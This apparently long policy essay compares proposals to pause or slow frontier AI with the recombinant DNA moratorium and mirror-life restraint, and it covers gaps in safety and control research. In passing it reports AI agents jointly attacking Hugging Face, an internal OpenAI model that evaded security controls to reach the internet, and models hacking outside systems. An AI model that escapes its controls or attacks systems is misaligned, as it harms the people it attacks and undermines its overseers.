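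Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk much lower, at 5% to 10%, although the questions are not identical. A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged, because Gan lowers the permitted hazard in proportion. The thresholds depend more on how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it is lost, the strategy that needed 69% of the fitted yield needs more than 100%. Gan also assumes that safety research never speeds up capability research, so the model leaves out the problem with human feedback.

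The model is therefore a poor forecast, but it is useful for showing what the optimistic argument requires. Anyone who says safety research will keep up has to believe that its yield is high enough and that its results will still apply to much stronger models. The counts of people and papers provide almost no evidence about either.

### Where the research is thinnest

Safety research could grow quickly and still neglect the subjects that matter most. Casper and Mindermann's research agenda, published in July 2026 after a meeting in Singapore, draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It treats child safety as comparatively mature. Tools already exist to filter abusive images from training data and detect them afterwards, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. But for systems in which many AI agents interact, researchers are still working out even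 the basic practices.

The numbers show a similar imbalance. In the table below, the papers come from the conference count and the staff from the 2025 analysis.

| Area | Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 | Share of safety papers | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 122 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% | 100 |
| Safety of multiple agents | 45 | 1.9% | 11 |
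| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 11 |

Control research tries to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad, for example by monitoring it and limiting its access. The staff figures are rough, because the analysis put each organisation in only one category and counted all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability. The conference figures leave out reports, preprints and blog posts. Evaluations look neglected in the conference figures but not in the staff figures, probably because METR and AISI mostly publish their own reports. Multi-agent safety and control have low numbers on both measures, so they probably are neglected.

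Both subjects were central to the July breach, in which hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together. Conference papers on interpretability had outnumbered those on multi-agent safety by about fifteen to one.

Open-weight models are another gap in safety research, because most existing safeguards assume that the developer still controls the model. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months, depending on the capability, and call for safety methods that survive deliberate retraining. Biderman told the Seoul workshop that almost nobody had seriously tried to develop safety methods designed for open models.

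A newer priority is checking the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems, including during safety evaluations. If people can't verify the supervising systems, more automated safety research may give them false confidence. Only three of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count address biological risk, which companies treat as one of the most serious dangers. The real gap is likely smaller, because some of that research probably appears in biology journals and some may be too sensitive to publish.

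More research would not close every gap. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability. Similarly, OpenAI did not run existing monitoring software on its July tests.

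## Recombinant DNA: a technology paused so that its risks could be assessed

AI companies do their safety research while they build stronger models. In 1974, molecular biologists instead stopped some promising experiments before anyone had been hurt, met to agree on precautions, and resumed most of the work about seven months later.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another, often a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides.

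### The letter and the conference

The alarm began when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in mice and hamsters, and a few scientists who heard of the plan were shocked, according to TIME's *Shaping Life In the Lab*. In 1973, scientists at a research conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the technique's dangers, and the academy set up a committee under Berg.

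In July 1974 the committee's eleven members, including Berg and Baltimore, published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that funds medical research, to have the hazards tested, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

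The committee admitted that it was concerned about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments. Two of its members, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had built some of the first recombinant plasmids, so they were asking for restrictions on their own field. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

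In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at work to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

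The participants also planned to develop weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". This plan was the pause's main technical result, but the pause produced very little knowledge about the hazard itself. Berg and colleagues wrote that scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive. Most of the evidence came later, while scientists worked under restrictions.

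### Rules that loosened with the evidence

An NIH committee met the day after Asilomar and began to turn the agreement into guidelines. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes the process in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, which set how weak the bacteria had to be.

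| Date | What scientists knew about the hazard | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Almost no experimental data | Voluntary deferral of two types of experiment |
| February 1975 | Still little, but weakened bacteria looked feasible | Most work allowed under containment, a few experiments deferred |
| Mid-1976 | NIH virologists were still planning a test of the tumour hazard | Detailed guidelines for institutions with NIH money |
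| June 1977 | Experts agreed that the usual laboratory strain, K-12, was harmless and that foreign DNA could not make it dangerous | NIH started preparing looser rules |
| December 1978 | Further expert meetings had covered viruses and plant diseases | Lower containment, and some experiments exempt |
| 1983 | Millions of recombinant copies made, and no hazard demonstrated | More exemptions and fewer approvals, after revisions about every three months |

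The agreement about K-12 was especially useful because most laboratories used that strain, so one finding applied to thousands of experiments. AI assessors have no equivalent, because even a new version of the same model has to be tested again.

NIH also commissioned a direct test of the hazard people had feared from Berg's experiment. Its virologists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to animals. Mice that received the live bacteria did not catch the virus, and in 1979 NIH announced that this kind of research was safe. By then it had relaxed the guidelines, relying mainly on expert judgement.

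The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which the virologists planned this test. According to an opinion column in Grist, they chose weakened bacteria over hardier ones partly because they feared controversy and regulation. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column adds that some test animals developed tumours anyway. The columnist is hostile to genetic engineering. The choice also had a scientific justification, since laboratories were using weakened bacteria for their real work, but the test could not show what a hardier strain would do.

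AISI avoids this weakness when it switches off a model's safeguards before testing it. If governments made the end of an AI pause depend on test results, they would have the same reason to keep companies from designing the tests.

People without scientific training also had a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on experiments at Harvard and MIT that required stricter containment, and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

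### Why the pause held, and whether AI is similar

In 1974 only a few groups could do the experiments, and some of their leaders had signed the letter. Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few companies. In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that the chips needed to train powerful models are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and that outsiders can count and audit computing power. Gene splicing needed no such equipment, and thousands of laboratories were using it by 1983. Inspectors could therefore probably check a pause in training large AI models more easily than a pause in recombinant DNA research, at least until others learn to build similar models with fewer chips.

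Most of the other conditions are weaker for AI. American biologists depended on government grants, and NIH made its guidelines mandatory for every institution that took its money. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no single funder can stop them. Control over chips might substitute for control over funding. Aguirre describes chips that would work only with a licence renewed at short intervals, so an authority could stop a model by refusing to renew it. But governments would have to create that system, whereas NIH already controlled the grants.

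Commercial stakes were also modest at the time of Asilomar, when the technique had no practical application. Industry soon became interested, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the full House or Senate, so federal law never made companies follow the guidelines. AI companies, by contrast, already have a mass market and huge investments to recover. At the growth rate METR measured, a seven-month halt would also mean giving up a nearly fourfold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete.

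A biologist could tell from the 1974 letter whether a planned experiment was on the list. An AI developer can say how much computing power a training run will use, but not exactly what the model will be able to do. A limit on computing power would therefore be clear, though it would also stop some harmless models. A ban on a dangerous ability would be hard to apply before training. Aguirre wants prohibitions to be defined as clearly as possible, and expects many grey areas in managing the general AI systems that already exist.

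The biologists agreed enough to stop, though some complained. AI researchers disagree about whether a pause is necessary. Even those who want one may keep working because they expect their rivals to, and a developer can get around a national ban by moving abroad. Aguirre concludes that governments would have to stop the companies and make agreements to stop each other. Such [proposals to halt or slow AI] would require much more than Berg's committee asked for.

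Recombinant DNA shows that scientists can pause a promising technology. The scientists at Asilomar expected it to revolutionise molecular biology, yet they had waited. But the case does not show that a pause would survive a race between rich companies and states. A biologist who waited risked being second to a discovery, whereas an AI company could lose its market and a government might fear losing a military advantage. The Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and its scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A voluntary agreement among scientists who published their work had no means of detecting such a programme.

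### Too narrow a question, or too much fear

One criticism of Asilomar is that the organisers reduced a large question to laboratory safety. Their statement has detailed advice on gloves, air filters and pipettes. It mentions that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture may cause serious problems in the longer term, but leaves them for later and does not discuss weapons or changes to human genes. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation, but notes that its broader implications are still controversial.

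An AI pause could be too narrow in the same way. If it ended as soon as companies could keep their agents inside a test environment, it would deal with the cause of the July breach but not with how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Yet the narrow question helped 150 people at Asilomar agree in a few days. A pause that had to settle every dispute about AI might never end. Setting a few specific conditions for resuming, and having legislators deal with the wider effects separately, would be more practical.

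Others think, probably rightly, that the scientists overestimated the hazard. Containment may explain some of the good safety record, but no harm appeared even as NIH kept loosening the rules. The pause was still not a mistake, because in 1974 nobody could rule out the danger, and waiting delayed the field's work by some months.

A mistaken pause in AI would delay more products and discoveries than one in recombinant DNA research. But the evidence of danger is also stronger. Berg's committee acted in 1974 before anyone had demonstrated a hazard, whereas AI agents have already broken into several companies. To make excessive caution easy to correct, the biologists started with strict rules and created a regular procedure for relaxing them. Anthropic loosened its biology filters on Claude Fable 5 in much the same way.

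### Mirror life

Biologists are now attempting a more ambitious kind of restraint with mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would be made entirely of the opposite forms. It cannot evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build it.

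In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. They argued that the bacteria could evade much of the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise the shapes of ordinary molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and most natural antibiotics might not work. The bacteria could spread like an invasive species and cause deadly infections in many species at once. Most of the 38 were sceptical of the risks at first, and some had regarded creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal.

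Their recommendation is stricter than Asilomar's. Berg's generation relied on containment, but Adamala and colleagues think nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because someone else could remove the safeguards. They would let scientists keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but would forbid making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

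With mirror life, the warning came long before the technology. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) said in November that nobody had yet created it and that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), no research group is known to be trying, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

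The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers doubted the wisdom of calling for moratoriums before anyone had established that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. A UK government advice note describes creating it as "extremely difficult if even possible". But RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because containment would be impossible once the knowledge had spread. Little would be lost by banning mirror life if it turned out to be impossible or harmless, so the case for acting early is strong.

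Governments have begun to act, mostly without passing laws. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. NIH used the same method in 1976, and it has the same gap, because stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. Britain has promised to work on reducing the risks. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation have jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

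So far this restraint has meant giving up very little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sees no practical benefit in mirror organisms, and mirror molecules are available by other means. Decisions about the intermediate steps will be harder. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard a mirror ribosome as a red line. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, so a mirror version could make useful drugs more cheaply but would also be a step toward mirror bacteria. AI developers already face this kind of choice, because improving a model's programming skill also makes it better at hacking.

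## Attempts to pause or slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Molecular biologists postponed their riskiest experiments when a committee of colleagues asked them to. In March 2023 thousands of people signed a similar request about AI, but no major company complied. By autumn 2026 the heads of several leading companies supported slower development, though the most prominent of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, still rejected a halt. His position is awkward because the usual argument that nobody can stop AI would also rule out much of what he now proposes.

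### Five premises

People who say that nobody can halt AI usually rely on some mixture of five premises. Companies compete, so a company that stops will lose customers and staff to its rivals. States compete as well, and none wants another to have the best AI first. If states agreed to stop, they would struggle to verify that everyone was complying. Know-how is spreading, so new developers could replace those that stopped. A halt would also deprive people of the medicines and wealth that better AI could bring.

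| Premise | Does it show that a halt is impossible? | Does it show that a halt is costly or unwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between companies | No, because a government could stop them all | Yes, for a company that stops alone |
| Rivalry between states | Only if no agreement is possible | Yes, for a country that stops alone for longer than its lead |
| Difficulty of verification | Yes, for a lasting agreement, if states can hide large training runs | Yes, because inspections are expensive and intrusive |
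| Spreading know-how | Only for a permanent halt | Yes, and more so every year |
| Forgone benefits | No | Yes |

Whether AI development can be stopped depends on what the companies want. Companies that would rather race whatever their rivals do will keep an agreement only if somebody can punish those who break it. If each would rather slow down as long as the others do, they mainly need a way to check on one another. Executives' public statements since July suggest that the companies would slow down if their rivals did, but executives can make such statements without acting on them. Either way, a government can order every company on its territory to stop, much as aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft.

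Rivalry between states is a bigger obstacle because no authority sits above them. But a country can stop by itself, and how much it would lose depends on how far ahead it is. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, by the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A three-month halt would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a two-year halt would use up all of it.

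The claim that AI development cannot be stopped depends most on whether compliance with an agreement could be verified. If a state could secretly train a frontier model, an agreement would restrain only the states that kept it. Treaty proposals typically limit the computing power used in training runs and have inspectors track the chips. This should work while frontier training needs large numbers of chips, but tracking chips cannot reveal whether researchers are developing methods that need far fewer.

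Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to train a language model, so a permanent halt could not rely on secrecy. A halt of a few years is more realistic, because people who know the method still need data centres to use it.

Together, the five premises show that a temporary halt would be expensive and would require governments to act, but not that it is impossible. They give good reason to doubt that a halt will happen, though politicians can change their minds.

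### From the pause letter to the accord

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

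More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

The letter's failure shows only that asking was not enough, though it is sometimes cited as proof that AI cannot be paused. The biologists of 1974 asked colleagues to give up a few experiments for some months, and several signatories did such experiments themselves. Most of the people who signed in 2023 did not run the laboratories they wanted to stop, and those laboratories had just found a mass market.

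In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that rivalry between companies and between countries made "powerful AI" inevitable. He described this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. If one company did not build it, he argued, others would do so almost as quickly, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could slow down modestly by using the lead he hoped limits on chip exports would give them.

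Amodei wanted governments to begin with limited rules, since stricter ones would need stronger evidence of a specific danger. In June he thought there was such evidence, at least for hacking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside tests and for a government power to block the release of dangerous models, as aviation authorities can with aircraft. He thought stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

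The following month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They warned that automated AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

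The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the statement came out and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. The signatories went on with their work in the meantime, unlike the biologists in 1974. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, explained why in a comment beneath the statement: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Another signatory supported the idea but warned that a badly designed scheme could make matters worse.

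The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. The term needs a definition because a company could use it for almost any delay. The group had earlier proposed an international deal first and serious domestic regulation later, but now thinks it may be better to start with American rules.

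Amodei adopted the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second was the breach at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

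He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers use, disagreed, and officials in Washington later called the idea a hoax.

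The White House responded with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator to check it again, and report to an independent committee of the board.

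None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may be why Huang could sign. The accord creates no legal duties either. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It could still be useful, since the third layer commits five rivals of varying caution and their chip supplier to some kind of outside check. But a board can choose a lenient evaluator, and the public has no right to see the findings.

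### A speed limit instead of a stop

Two months later Amodei published a sequel with more specific proposals, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause, but only the first has much to do with feasibility, and only if those states would reject or break any agreement. Amodei evidently thinks a single company can stop, because he adds that Anthropic would do so if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

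He asks Congress for a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
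- Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
- After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones.
- The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes thresholds that would block more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match.

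This law would give the US government most of what it needs to halt frontier AI at home, because a regulator who can block one training run can block all of them. Amodei's objection to a halt must therefore rest mainly on what would be lost by stopping and on competition with China. That objection is reasonable, since an indefinite stop would use up much more of a country's lead than a delay of some weeks, but it is different from saying that a halt is impossible.

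The fourth part deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. METR's estimate that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress is more informative, because more code does not mean proportionally better models. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, and Amodei wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, and Anthropic described it in June as "not inevitable".

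Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic itself has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment that it may extend. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. During the 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work, and for anything else that does not advance later models' capabilities.

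### How much time the limits buy

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers go on working with the previous model. Suppose that research goes $s$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of $W$ days, the company gets through work that would have taken $W/s$ days with the new model, so the delay is

$$D = W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

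| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Today's figures are probably near the top of the table. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is nearly double what it would be without AI, but each new model presumably adds a smaller speedup over its predecessor. Anthropic's rule would then delay it by a few days per model.

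The limit has more effect as self-improvement speeds up. If models could build their successors in two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the time between generations. Without the wait, that time could keep shrinking until people could no longer follow what was happening.

The wait also gives assessors time to test a new model before the company uses it to develop its successor. AISI needed four days for its hardest hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so 14 days is just about enough for tests that are ready to run, but leaves little time to fix any problems assessors find. In 60 to 90 days, a company could also retrain the model or improve its monitoring, but even 90 days would be too short for another biology trial like the one in 2025.

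Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the growth rate METR reports, the length of tasks that models can complete rises by about 30% in six weeks. The delay should set Anthropic back by less than that, since it can keep improving the models it already has.

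The company says it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is using the time to move more than 100 others, including some of the most senior. It also reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. These steps are more convincing than the 14 days, because they cost money and move people who would otherwise be making models more capable. The count of security problems is less useful, since nobody outside the company knows how many were serious.

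Like Anthropic, OpenAI has slowed down. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the same day as Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

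Anthropic's shares, which it first sold to the public in November, rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected a six-week delay to seriously harm the company. Anthropic still faces competitive pressure. The day before the announcement, as Constantin notes, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

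### What an evaluator inside a company can check

A speed limit needs somebody to enforce it, and outsiders cannot see whether a company uses an unreleased model for research. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

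Without needing to understand how a model works, an evaluator with access to computing records could check when pretraining began and which model ran each research job during a waiting period. They could also check whether the monitoring software was switched on during a hacking test, a check that would have mattered in July.

Other judgements are harder. Somebody would have to decide which models have the "significantly greater capabilities" that bring them under the law. Anthropic's rule allows safety research during the wait, but research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Evaluators could flag such cases but would often have to rely on the company's own description of a project's purpose. The thresholds in the fifth part of the law would be harder still to apply, because they require measuring whether safety has kept up with capability. The researchers who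 met in Seoul in July heard that the field has almost no way to do this.

Independence is the other difficulty. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can presumably end the arrangement. A legal right of access would solve this problem. METR's assessors also had to leave most of the evidence they found most informative out of their published report. Amodei suggests that companies give such sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators instead of publishing them. The public would have to trust these people, who would at least not work for the company.

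### Was extra time useless in 2023?

Amodei supports slowing down now but thinks it "made little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023. He writes that the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

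He is clearly right about some research. Nobody could have studied how messages between hundreds of agents lead them to carry out an attack when models could barely finish a task alone.

Some AI research on simple models has carried over to more complex ones, just as biologists learned much of what they know about human genes from bacteria. In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a dictionary of features for a one-layer toy language model. Within a year they used the same basic method to find tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. With six more months, they might have gone further before stronger models arrived.

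Amodei's argument is weakest for work that does not involve models. When the 2023 letter came out, no government had an institute for testing frontier models, no law required companies to report safety incidents, and nobody had a system for tracking chips. Setting these up takes years, however good the models are. Amodei complained in June that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the time that Congress takes to act.

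His answer, also from June, is that in 2023 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed the main dangers while burdening companies with pointless paperwork. That is a fair objection to detailed rules for models, but not to chip tracking or secure test environments, which are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. More than three years after the letter, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking governments to begin developing such tools.

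Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting forever, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Waiting makes sense only if early findings go out of date quickly, as Gan's model of a pause suggests. Amodei's reason for acting now is that models already show some of the dangerous behaviour and may soon reach critical levels of capability. That is a good reason to slow down in 2026, but it doesn't show that the time since 2023 had little value.

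His measures would also provide far less than the year or two he wants. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay each generation by 45 days, so it would take about eight generations to gain one year. With a 14-day wait, it would take more than fifty. Most of the extra time would have to come from blocking or postponing training, the part of his plan that most resembles a pause.

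### Stop the car, or let the companies drive

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow down to 50, though he thought the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits will give them 84 extra days.

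Even that overstates the delay, as Häggström partly acknowledges, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. The six waits would add 42 days if each new model doubled the speed of research, and 17 days if each made it 1.25 times as fast.

Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Geoffrey Irving also wants a pause, because he expects the main disputes about superintelligence to remain open until it is too late. But stopping alone gains little time directly. If the leading companies are a few months apart, the others reach the same point a few months after the leader stops, and the company that worried most loses its influence over what happens next. Häggström's side of the debate relies on the possibility that a unilateral stop would shock governments into acting. Nobody knows whether it would, and the company would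 find it hard to try twice.

Amodei's alternative is what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

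Others fear that any slowdown would let China take the lead. Going by the table above, if a 90-day wait delayed each American model by 45 days, the delay over four generations would be about six months, the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means: stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, no remote access to American data centres, better security for models, and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, slower American progress would slow them somewhat too. But export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and they do not make a joint agreement easier to negotiate.

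David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replies to companies that ask for a slowdown that they are already free to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that a single company can. But the companies say they want to slow down together, and they may not be free to do that. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks also ignores companies that prefer not to slow down. Amodei warns, in a passage that Stanton quotes, that a single defector would be enough to endanger everyone.

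After the White House accord, Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objects that companies cannot police themselves. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, the warnings reached executives who then dismissed them, and an accord that leaves the same executives in charge will not solve that problem. Amodei largely agrees with Karpf, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies, including his own, as a complete solution.

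Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, of the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

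### Preparing for harm without predicting it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor recommend making society better able to absorb harm from AI and recover from it. They reject the choice between stopping AI and assessing every danger in advance.

They would put most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Software companies can use AI to find and repair their own flaws before attackers exploit them. Firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers want to build. These measures don't depend on knowing which model an attacker will use, so they also work against attacks that use open-weight models.

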